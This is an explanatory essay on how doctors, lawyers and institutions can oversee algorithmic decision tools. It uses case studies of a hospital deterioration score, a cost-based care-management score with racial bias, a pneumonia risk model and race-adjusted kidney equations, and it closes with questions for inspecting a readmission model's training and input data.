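# Professional Oversight of Algorithmic Decision Tools

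## What does it mean for a profession to oversee a decision tool?

Doctors, nurses, lawyers and other licensed practitioners increasingly use decision tools, which are software that scores, classifies, ranks or recommends to inform a decision about a person or a case. One such tool might estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, and another might rank a company's emails by their likely relevance to a lawsuit. Professional oversight means that the practitioners who rely on a tool, acting alone or through their institutions and associations, examine it, limit its use and press its developers to change it. The American Medical Association reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81 percent of US physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38 percent in 2023. That figure covers AI of any kind, including software for paperwork, so the share who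 use decision tools is probably lower.

### A risk score in a patient's record

On a general medical ward at Stanford Hospital in California, a patient's electronic record shows the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that estimates the risk that the patient will soon get much worse. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. When it reaches 65, an automatic alert prompts the patient's nurse and doctor to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps, but it doesn't require any particular step. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examines this arrangement in four units between January 2021 and November 2022.

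The developer, Epic Systems, derived the index from past hospital stays with known outcomes. These stays are the training data, and the outcome recorded for each is the label, which the tool learns to predict. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) gives the label as a move to intensive care or a call to an emergency team within 12 hours, or death within 38 hours. The label is partly a proxy, because moves and calls are staff actions that stand in for the bodily decline doctors care about. A patient who got worse on a ward but recovered without anyone calling the team would count in the training data as having stayed well.

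Input data are the facts about the present patient, here 31 clinical measures from the electronic record. A doctor can catch an input error, such as a mistyped blood pressure, at the bedside, but the doctor at Stanford would have no way to see a fault in the training data, such as a shortage of rural patients among the past cases. Byrd and colleagues note that detailed demographic information about Epic's training set is not public. A 2021 comparison of warning scores, *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, reported that Epic had not published the index's structure, parameters or training procedures either.

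Hospitals set the threshold, which is the score above which a tool flags a case. In choosing it, they trade off sensitivity (which lawyers call recall), the share of true cases the tool finds, against positive predictive value (or precision), the share of flagged cases that are true. Stanford tested the index on the records of 6,232 of its own patients, a step called local validation, and chose 65 because precision and recall both reached 20 percent there. About one in five flagged patients deteriorated within 6 to 18 hours, and about four in five of the patients who deteriorated set off no alert in time. The researchers told Medical Xpress (2024) that this was accurate enough "to warrant a conversation."

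Byrd and colleagues found that the trade-off can be steep. Their health system ran a silent trial, in which eight hospitals in the American Midwest used the same index but hid the scores from clinicians. They then measured what different thresholds would have produced.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Flagged scores to check per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.4 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 48 |
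| 63.9 | 10.8% | 8.2% | 12 |
| 68.3 | 7.9% | 10.0% | 10 |

These figures look much worse than Stanford's, but the two hospital systems counted differently. Byrd and colleagues treated every 15-minute score as a separate prediction, and their records did not reliably capture calls to emergency teams.

The last basic term, context of use, covers the people, setting, task and point in the work for which a tool is used. At Stanford, the tool was used for adults on general medical units, except those who had chosen comfort care only, and its alert reached the nurse and doctor together, early enough for them to act. Epic left labor and delivery patients out of its training data, so there would be little evidence to support using the same score on a maternity ward.

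Context seems to have mattered a good deal to the result. Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score fell just below 65 with those whose highest score fell just above it, reasoning that the two groups were otherwise alike. Emergency calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests were together 10.4 percentage points less common among patients just above the line. The estimate is imprecise (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points), and it lost statistical significance when the researchers included patients further from the threshold. They found no significant difference in deaths. They also stress that they tested the score, alert and joint meeting as a package. The tool is wrong about most of the patients it flags, but it may still have helped because of what a nurse and a doctor did with it.

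### Pasquale's proposal

In a 2016 essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, *Shadow of the smart machine*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale wrote that doctors should ideally be able to inspect the data that go into their tools, restrict the contexts in which the tools are used, and demand outputs that avoid disparate impacts. He thought attorneys and other professionals should be able to do the same. A disparate impact arises when a rule or tool that is neutral on its face burdens one protected group more than another. The deterioration index may be an example. Byrd and colleagues found that it was 0.64 times as sensitive for American Indian and Alaska Native patients as for White patients, but the study included only 33 hospital stays in which an American Indian or Alaska Native patient deteriorated, too few to be conclusive.

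The proposal takes up barely two sentences of a short essay and leaves a lot open. "Inputs (data)" could mean the training data, the input data or both. Pasquale does not say whether a single doctor or a whole hospital should hold the power to restrict, or what happens if a developer refuses a demand. He does distinguish these powers from another remedy he favored, letting experts inspect the code of firms under suspicion. Inspecting code is a job for a watchdog looking for wrongdoing, while a doctor can ask which patients a tool was trained on without knowing how to program.

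Pasquale was answering people who expected software to replace the professions. Richard and Daniel Susskind made the most sweeping version of this prediction in *The Future of the Professions*, which he reviewed in *Automating the Professions* for the Los Angeles Review of Books. As he reads them, machines will monitor what professionals do, record the results and reproduce them, until nearly every profession is close to fully automated. Brooklyn Law School's *Humanizing Automation* (2021) describes a similar forecast in medicine, by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

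Part of Pasquale's reply was technical. He pointed to makers of skin cancer apps who had settled with the US Federal Trade Commission because they lacked evidence for their claims, and he asked why anyone should expect diagnostic robots soon if apps that merely informed patients were not ready. That argument is weaker now. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) observes that large language models already support diagnosis and treatment, and cites a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. The rest of Pasquale's reply does not depend on what software can do. He argued that the Susskinds wrongly reduced the professional's role to delivering expertise. In his view, professionals also have to settle conflicts of values, such as whether to extend a patient's life or protect its quality, and society recognizes the seriousness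 of those choices by holding a human directly responsible for them.

Pasquale's book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) turned this position into rules for the people who build and deploy machines. The first law, as worded in *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from the book, is that "robotic systems and AI should complement professionals, not replace them." The second forbids machines that counterfeit humanity, and the third forbids machines that intensify arms races. The fourth, which bears directly on oversight, requires every system to indicate its creator, controller and owner. Pasquale gave a political reason for the first law in an interview with Commonweal, saying that at their best, professions give working people a share of power over their sector, so that capital and politicians do not govern it alone.

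The opposing view, first argued in books, now appears in draft legislation. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for US state legislators, has a *Clinical AI Services Act* under which a state would license companies to run clinical AI services. The bill's stated aim is oversight that protects public health "rather than the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions."

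### What makes a profession a possible overseer

Many people use software at work without being expected to oversee it. The case for giving doctors and lawyers that role rests on how their occupations are organized. A profession, in the ordinary sense, is an occupation whose members hold a license, owe a duty of care to each client, share specialized knowledge and answer to their peers for misconduct.

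Licensing means that a professional who oversees a decision tool can be penalized. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes how this works for clinicians in the United States, who need an accredited degree, national examinations and a period of supervised training before they practice. Hospitals then decide which procedures each clinician may perform, and state medical boards can fine clinicians or suspend or revoke their licenses.

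The duty of care gives the overseer a reason to take the client's side. Delacroix (2018), in *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, argues that this duty differs in kind from what other experts owe. A climber trusts a mountain guide with their life, but someone facing a murder charge or a grave diagnosis also risks losing any say in who they are, and a careless professional can make that worse. She therefore favors systems that help lawyers meet their responsibility over systems that replace them. A developer usually has obligations to the hospital or firm that bought the tool, and the patient or client is not a party to that contract.

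Shared knowledge lets practitioners judge whether a tool's answer makes sense, but professions agree less than outsiders suppose. Pasquale, in *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, reports that when American physician groups began to write guidelines for common conditions, congestive heart failure alone ended up with at least five. Doctors who usually worked for the defense in malpractice cases drafted permissive guidelines, and those who usually worked for plaintiffs drafted strict ones. Peer discipline has limits too. The sociologist Andrew Abbott remarked in *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship* (1998) that malpractice lawyers did more to discipline American doctors than the doctors' own boards did, and critics have long argued that licensing mainly protects a monopoly.

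Abbott thought that checklists of this sort miss the main point, which is jurisdiction, the link between a profession and the work it controls. Professions constantly compete for jurisdiction, using abstract knowledge to do so. Psychiatrists took neurotic patients from neurologists, and lawyers and accountants fought in the 1920s over who could advise on income tax, with neither side winning. Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes Abbott's argument that abstract knowledge lets a profession redefine its problems and take over new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism and hyperactivity. By the same logic, medicine could make assessing decision tools part of medical work if doctors were willing to learn how.

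Abbott's theory also covers tools, because he wrote that expertise can reside in people, things or organizations. Legal forms and calculating machines held expertise long before computers did, and experts often kept control of them, as lawyers did with their citation system. In these terms, Pasquale's three powers are a claim that decision tools should stay inside the jurisdiction of the people who use them. In 1998 Abbott saw little threat from expertise in things, because they took over only the most routine work and could not change themselves. Neither reason is reliable today, when software supports diagnosis and developers can retrain it on new cases. His worry about organizations has held up better. He warned that librarians were coming to depend both on the private vendors of databases and on the employers who paid for access. A hospital doctor who uses Epic's index depends on a vendor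 and an employer in the same way.

### Who does the overseeing

A profession oversees a tool at three levels, which differ in scope. The most familiar is individual review, in which one practitioner considers one output. The Stanford nurse and doctor do this when they meet over an alert. They can compare the score with the patient's condition and decide that it is wrong, but they cannot learn from one patient whether the tool fails a whole group, and an alert does not prompt them to think about the people the tool missed. Designers use the term "contestability" for software that helps its users question and correct it at this point.

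Institutional approval covers the choices made before any alert. Someone at Stanford had to decide to use the index, set the threshold at 65 and send the alert to nurse and doctor together. Hospitals increasingly give such decisions to a committee, which can order a silent trial, look at results across thousands of patients and switch a tool off. As the buyer, the hospital can also bargain over training data in a way that no single doctor can. Whether its committee counts as professional oversight depends on who sits on it, since people outside the profession run many hospitals. Doctors appear to care who decides. Fierce Healthcare, in *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*, reports that 85 percent of the physicians surveyed want a say in whether their practice adopts AI.

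Professional bodies set rules for every member, wherever they work, through codes of ethics, guidelines and training standards. Occasionally they also build the tool. The Royal College of Physicians in Britain developed the National Early Warning Score, which does much the same job as Epic's index. Anyone can read the score's formula, but that has not made it accurate. Byrd and colleagues describe scores of this older type as neither sensitive nor specific, and as a source of alert fatigue.

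State regulation differs from professional oversight because it binds people whether or not a profession agrees. The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may market an AI tool that counts as a medical device, and it has authorized more than 1,250 to date, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026). An authorization does not specify which threshold a hospital should set. Legislatures can also require individual review. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) describes several state laws, including a 2025 Nebraska law that requires a physician or other qualified professional to give health insurance claims a final review. Medical boards combine professional oversight with state regulation, since doctors sit on them but the state gives them their power. In May 2026, according to MG+M's *Curb Your AI* (2026), Pennsylvania's board sued a generative AI company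 for the unlawful practice of medicine over chatbot characters that posed as health care professionals. In Abbott's terms, the board was using state authority to defend a jurisdiction.

Testing by the developer is different again, because the developer chooses the measure. Epic's figures for its deterioration index show how much that choice can matter. A common measure is the probability that a tool scores a patient who deteriorates higher than one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic first reported an average of 0.801, using one score per hospital stay. In late 2022 it began counting every score during the stay, saying that this better matched what clinicians experience, and by 2023 its reported average was 0.710. Byrd and colleagues, working with their own patients, got 0.685 by the first method and 0.759 by the second, an increase where Epic's reported average had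 fallen after the same change.

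## What do practitioners and developers each contribute?

Epic's reported accuracy changed when the company changed how it counted. A developer's choice of label can matter even more, because a tool may predict its label well and still fail to do what its buyers intended. Spotting such a failure usually takes some knowledge of both the work and statistics, and few people have both.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

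American health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use decision tools to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used tools, at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the hospital asked their primary care doctors to consider whether the program would help.

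Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial tool works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this one's inputs, label and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with medical records showing how sick those patients became. They could therefore check whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At a given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anemia and kidney failure.

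The developer had deliberately left race out of the inputs. The problem was the label, each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Judged by spending, the tool treated the two groups almost identically. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poorer access to transport, less trust in the health system and doctors' biases. Because the health system spent less on Black patients who were just as sick, an accurate forecast of spending would understate their illness.

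To estimate how many sick Black patients the tool passed over, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. To find a practical fix, they trained three new models, changing only the label, on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

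| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share, and the new model lost only about four percentage points on costs. The developer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process.

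Nobody had noticed the problem. Developers had little reason to look for it, because the whole industry judged these tools by how well they predicted spending, as the Society of Actuaries did when it compared the ten most widely used. Doctors had a better chance of noticing, because they knew their patients and made many of the enrollment decisions, but they barely corrected the score. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, a difference that is not statistically significant. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have produced 26.9 percent. These simulations leave out administrative factors that also affected enrollment, so they are only a rough guide to the doctors' choices.

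### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which a group of American institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which learn complicated patterns that people cannot easily read. On one set of patients, they scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors, scored 0.77. The team also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

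Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. The label recorded whether patients died after the care they got, but doctors deciding whom to admit needed to know who would die without that care. A tool that treated asthma as a sign of low risk could have led hospitals to send home the patients their treatment had been saving.

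In the account given in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), the developers noticed that the rule looked odd, though popular versions of this story tend to credit the doctors with catching the error. Noticing it took no medical training. The developers raised it at the next project meeting, and the doctors explained how it could be true. Besides the intensive treatment, the doctors thought people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. They knew what tends to happen to a patient before and after the facts that end up in a record.

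The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. It could have dealt with the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but it worried more that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also do well because doctors treat them aggressively. The team chose logistic regression instead, where it could change the weight on asthma directly.

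Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the pneumonia patients with a model that is both accurate and readable. It calculates risk as a sum:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for pairs of factors

A doctor can view each f as a curve on a graph. Each extra point in the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The model scored 0.857 on the scale where a coin toss scores 0.5, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same patients. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. The 1990s team had missed these two patterns, and the researchers suspected they had the same cause as the asthma one. An expert can delete or redraw such a curve.

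Being able to edit a model is useful, but edits are hard to check. Patients in the test set received the same aggressive care as those in the training set, so a corrected model would probably look less accurate on them. Somebody has to judge how dangerous pneumonia would be for asthmatic patients without intensive care, and the records contain little evidence about that. Caruana and colleagues show how experts could make the correction but do not report a trial of a corrected model on patients.

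Whether the model needs correcting depends on how it will be used. Caruana points out that an insurer setting prices wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die under normal care, and the original pattern is right for that purpose.

### The race coefficient in kidney equations

Medical experts can also introduce faults. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is slow and invasive, so laboratories use an equation to estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. For about two decades, the standard American equations gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex.

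In *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) trace the adjustment to an equation that kidney researchers published in 1999, using data from 1,628 patients, about 12 percent of them Black. Black patients in the study had higher creatinine than White patients whose kidneys filtered equally well, so the researchers multiplied Black patients' estimates by about 1.2. A 2009 equation based on more people reduced the multiplier to 1.159. The multiplier could matter near a cutoff. American patients can join the waiting list for a kidney transplant when their estimate is 20 or below, and multiplying by 1.159 raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21.

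The researchers explained the difference by saying that Black people have more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues find the evidence for this weak because the studies behind it used convenience samples and unvalidated ways of assessing muscle. Race was also measured poorly, since study staff assigned it, probably by looking at patients' skin.

Supporters of including race had better arguments than the one about muscle. *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2021) notes that race was a predictor of carefully measured kidney function in the original study and again in the pooled data behind the 2009 equation. Many people regarded the 1999 equation as progress because it included Black patients, whereas an earlier equation had relied on 249 White men. Supporters also warned that lower estimates could lead doctors to give Black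 patients too little chemotherapy, withhold the diabetes drug metformin from them or exclude them from clinical trials.

Opponents replied that race is a social category and a bad stand-in for whatever was raising creatinine. The equations with the multiplier performed poorly in African countries, which is evidence against the idea that the multiplier captured a biological trait of Black people. Opponents also argued that the multiplier delayed care. Mohottige and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,658 Black patients in which removing it brought them to the transplant threshold 1.9 years sooner. Delgado and colleagues cautioned, however, that nobody had conclusively traced existing disparities in kidney care to the equations.

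The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology (ASN) set up a task force in 2020 to settle the matter. Its members included patients, kidney doctors, and specialists in laboratory medicine, pharmacy and epidemiology. According to ASN (2021), the group worked for ten months and narrowed 26 possible approaches to five. It recommended that laboratories immediately adopt a new creatinine equation that does not include race. It also called for wider use of cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on race, age and sex than creatinine does.

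The statistical details mattered because just deleting the race multiplier from the 2009 equation would have made it underestimate Black patients' kidney function by a median of 7.1 units (milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size). The new equation came from fitting the data again without race, which divided the error between the groups. Its estimates are typically 3.6 units too low for Black patients and 3.9 too high for everyone else, while the old equation's were 3.7 too high for Black patients and 0.5 too high for others. The reform therefore made estimates for other patients less accurate, and it reversed the direction of the error for Black patients without making it much smaller.

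The supporters' statistical concern was therefore partly justified. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, describes work by Hsu and colleagues in which removing race from creatinine equations made them more biased and less accurate. They also found that race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C. Measuring cystatin C therefore seems a more satisfying solution than either version of the creatinine equation.

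### How the knowledge divides

Practitioners know how records are created. In the pneumonia data, 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues concluded that hospitals had entered zero whenever a rate was normal or nobody had measured it. Patients with no result for a common kidney test were at lower risk, apparently because doctors do not order the test for people who look well. A developer may treat such gaps as missing numbers, while a doctor or nurse would recognize that they resulted from somebody's decision.

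Practitioners also know what harm an error can do. Sending home a pneumonia patient who needs intensive care may be fatal, but an unnecessary admission also carries risks, especially for people with weak immune systems. The harm from a wrong estimate of kidney function depends on the decision that follows. An overestimate may delay a transplant, and an underestimate may lead to an inadequate dose of a cancer drug. Common accuracy statistics do not reflect these differences unless someone builds them in.

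Developers know about sampling, so they can judge whether the patients in the data resemble those the tool will be used on. They also know how to estimate statistical error and recognize patterns that come from chance. The pneumonia model showed the risk of death falling after age 100, which Caruana and colleagues dismissed as probably an accident because the data included very few people that old. They could also show where expert judgment lost information. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges that made clinical sense. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on those ranges instead of the exact values, its accuracy score dropped by about 0.01.

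Detecting some faults requires both kinds of knowledge. Leakage, for example, occurs when the training data include information that would not be available at the moment of prediction. Suppose a tool for predicting sepsis uses an order for antibiotics as an input. A developer would know that unusually high accuracy can be a sign of leakage, and a nurse would know that the doctor ordered the antibiotics for suspected sepsis.

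Developers do consult practitioners, but often for limited purposes. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 publications about machine-learning systems that mentioned experts. Many never defined expertise, and developers tended to use experts for textbook knowledge, such as labeling data. That would not have helped much with the care-management score or the pneumonia model. Spending and death were already in the records, and the developers needed someone to ask whether those were the right things to predict. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024), a doctoral thesis that draws on fieldwork with scientists and software developers, recommends continuing collaboration instead of occasional consultation. Simkute also describes a growing gap within professions between newer members who understand AI but lack experience and older members who have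 experience but don't understand AI as well. If that is right, a hospital can't assume that its most senior doctor is the best person to advise developers.

### From explanation to contestability

*Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2020) argues that professionals need more than transparent tools or explanations of outputs, which are common proposals for bringing practitioners and developers together. Its main example is predictive coding, software that lawyers use to sort documents in litigation. A 2019 version of the paper applied the same argument to clinical tools.

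They describe three challenges. First, nobody writes the rules of a machine-learning tool. It derives them from data, whereas older expert systems used rules that programmers took from skilled practitioners. Second, professionals could read and question those older rules, but with many current models they can only guess at the reasoning by comparing inputs with outputs. Third, a tool's behavior can differ from case to case and change over time, so what a doctor learns about it this year may not hold next year.

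Transparency has limits, because people may be unable to follow a model even with full access to its code and data. Explanations are difficult too. Mulligan and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 social science articles, which found that people's explanations are selective and usually compare one outcome with another. A patient rated at high risk of breast cancer may want to know why the tool did not rate her at medium risk, which a list of the model's 500 factors would not tell her. Mulligan and colleagues add that research has not settled whether explanations lead to better decisions.

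The care-management score suggests a partial defense of transparency, because its most important fault was the choice of label, which a developer can disclose in one sentence. Mulligan and colleagues would probably not object, since they include training data, inputs and decision rules among the things professionals may need to know. They criticize stopping at disclosure, which leaves the professional a passive reader.

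They propose contestability, and they ask more of it than a chance to question an output: users' corrections should also help to shape how the tool works. A formal appeal comes after a decision and outside the software. In a contestable tool, disagreement is part of ordinary use. Mulligan and colleagues take three design principles from Hirsch and colleagues, who had built a machine-learning system for psychotherapy:

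- Developers should release the tool in stages to expert users, in settings that encourage feedback, and use what they learn to improve its accuracy.
- Users should be able to break a combined score into its parts and trace each prediction back to what produced it, so that they can dispute a particular step.
- Users should be able to ask questions and record disagreements, and the system should monitor itself for overall effects that could harm vulnerable people.

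The readable pneumonia model partly satisfies the second principle, because a doctor can look at the curve for asthma and object to it. Tracing would have been less useful with the care-management score, because a doctor who traced one patient's score back to its sources would have found a reasonable forecast of spending. To discover the bias, someone would have had to collect many disagreements and compare them by race, as the third principle implies. Even that might have failed, because enrollment followed the scores so closely. A tool that incorporates experts' corrections can also incorporate their mistakes. In 1999, many kidney specialists would have considered the race multiplier in the kidney equations a correction.

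Contesting a tool also takes effort. Simkute found in her review of earlier research that experts often see explanations as frustrating and unhelpful, and so don't engage with them. Staff on a busy ward could respond the same way to software that requires more engagement.

Mulligan and colleagues call contestable design "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques." They expect the right information and forms of interaction to vary between professions and tasks. Their early examples are Google's What-If Tool, which lets users change the data and compare how models respond, and LIME, a method that builds a simple approximation of a complex model around a single prediction. Both present information about a model, but developers would still have to build them into software that a lawyer or doctor could use to challenge the model. The chapter's minimum recommendation, which is easier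 to carry out now, is that professionals choose settings such as thresholds in the context of use, instead of accepting the developer's defaults, and keep those settings visible to users. Stanford did the first part, choosing settings in context, with Epic's index.

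## How does a practitioner inspect training data and input data?

Practitioners have to find out what data a tool learned from before they can choose a sensible threshold or dispute a label. Suppose a hospital wants to phone discharged patients who are likely to be readmitted within 30 days, and is considering the readmission model in the Johns Hopkins ACG system, a widely used commercial tool for estimating patients' risks. The model is a logistic regression whose inputs include each patient's diagnoses and earlier use of care.

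Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, assessed this model and three other readmission scores with a checklist of 11 questions. They found the most uncertainty about the ACG model and the most potential for bias in two simpler scores, LACE and HOSPITAL. Six of the seven authors worked at Johns Hopkins. The team relied on published literature and did not run the scores on patients, so their results show where to look for problems but not how large they are.

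### Six questions about a readmission score

The questions below start with those that people can mostly answer by reading. If the developer left out the hospital's main patient group or chose the wrong label, the hospital can stop there without paying for a data analysis.

| Question | Document or query that answers it | What a practitioner can judge without statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who is in the data, and who is missing? | The developer's description of its patients and exclusions; a count of the hospital's own discharges by age, race and insurance | Whether a familiar kind of patient is absent |
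| 2. What does the label record, and who assigned it? | The label's definition in the technical report; a sample of patient charts | Whether the label fits the hospital's purpose |
| 3. Is any input known only after the event? | A list of inputs with the time the record system stored each one | When staff really enter each item |
| 4. Which inputs stand in for race, income or access to care? | The full list of inputs, with weights if possible | Which inputs depend on access, but not how much they distort the score |
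| 5. How old are the data? | The dates of the training data; the hospital's list of changes since then | Whether care or record keeping has changed |
| 6. Does the hospital record live inputs as the developer recorded the training inputs? | A comparison of live and archived data for the same patients | Whether an item means the same thing in both, but not the effect on accuracy |

Johns Hopkins developed the ACG models from insurance claims, the bills that hospitals and doctors send to insurers. People without insurance produce few claims, so a hospital that treats many of them should worry about the first question. An advantage of claims is that the insurer gets a bill whichever hospital readmits the patient. Models built from one hospital's records often miss patients who return somewhere else. *Construction and internal validation of a machine learning model* counted 31 readmissions among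 720 hip surgery patients but could not detect any at other hospitals. Developers also drop incomplete records. *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* included only stays with a valid patient identifier and a known interval between visits, although a live tool would also have to score patients with less complete records.

The label in the ACG model is an unplanned readmission. In claims data, a computer rule usually assigns this label from billing codes, and the rules vary. Some hospitals count any return through the emergency department as unplanned, and Wang and colleagues found no research on how such adjustments affect different groups of patients. A doctor can check a rule by reading charts. In *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding* (Havranek, Bosancic and colleagues, 2026), reviewers read the records of 300 readmissions at a Swiss hospital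 group. Of those that a version of the US Medicare rule had flagged as unplanned, 94.1 percent were unplanned. In *Avoidable readmission in Hong Kong*, reviewers found that 2 of 605 supposed readmissions were transfers between hospitals.

So the label seems to record unplanned returns fairly accurately, but the hospital may want to predict something else. Readmission measures the use of care, much as cost did in the care-management score, so a patient who gets worse but cannot reach a hospital counts as a success. So does a patient who dies at home, unless the developer counts deaths separately. Many readmissions would have happened whatever the hospital did. The Swiss reviewers judged only 10 of 267 unplanned readmissions "most likely preventable." They judged 155 "potentially preventable," a loose category covering any return related to a condition treated during the first stay.

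Havranek and colleagues then compared these judgments with each patient's risk as predicted by a statistical model. Among patients who had come back, the odds that the readmission was potentially preventable were 6.6 times as high in the third with the lowest predicted risk as in the third with the highest (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 12.8). A very sick patient may return even after good care, whereas the return of a fairly healthy one suggests that something went wrong. The average predicted risk was 3.2 percent in the lowest third and 18.7 percent in the highest, so high scorers still come back far more often, and the result doesn't show that the hospital should phone low scorers instead. But it is a good reason to ask whether the people with the highest scores are the ones a phone call would help.

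Leakage mostly occurs when a model uses data that would not yet exist at the time of prediction. Hospital coders finalize diagnosis codes after a patient leaves, but the ACG score would have to be ready at discharge. *Personalized predictions of patient outcomes during and after hospitalization using artificial intelligence* acknowledges this problem in its own readmission model, which used a primary diagnosis code that a live system would not yet have. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, show how misleading such codes can be when the outcome occurs during the same stay. They trained models to predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. The best model had an accuracy score of 0.976, close to the maximum of 1. Its most influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain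 death and palliative care, which would be useless as early warnings.

The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used public data from the same hospital. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome during the stay, 37 used that stay's diagnosis codes, despite explicit warnings in the data's documentation. Codes from the first stay can't reveal a later readmission as plainly as "brain death" reveals a death, but they can still make a tool perform better in testing than it will in live use. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each item, because other timestamps can mislead. Even when a flag marks a condition as present on admission, coders added that flag later. Codes from earlier stays are usually safe to use. A nurse or medical coder can go through the list of inputs and say when each one is entered, without using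 statistics.

Proxies are harder to spot because each one looks medically reasonable. The ACG model uses diagnoses, medications and past use of care. Wang and colleagues point out that Black patients and patients with low incomes are more likely to use the emergency department for routine problems, so the same number of visits may indicate different degrees of illness. People with better access to care also get more tests and diagnoses, which can make them look sicker than they are. One stroke model that Wang and colleagues cite used colon cancer screening and sinusitis as predictors, which have little to do with strokes but identified people who saw doctors often. A clinician could question such an input immediately, but measuring its effect requires comparing results across groups. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found no such comparison for any of the four scores. In *Evaluating Algorithmic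 Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024), Wang, Weiner and colleagues tested LACE, a modified HOSPITAL score and a modified Medicare measure on 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida, but they did not test the ACG model.

The age of training data matters to the extent that something has changed since they were collected. American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes in October 2015, so a developer with older data has to translate them. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested a model that predicts a bowel infection patients catch in hospital, using archived University of Michigan records from 2019–20 and 2020–21. The model ranked patients about as well in the second year (0.783, against 0.778 in the first), despite the pandemic, but its predicted probabilities became less accurate. If the readmission score behaved similarly,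 a hospital that phones the top 5 percent of patients might notice little, but one that phones everybody with a risk above 20 percent could end up phoning too many or too few people.

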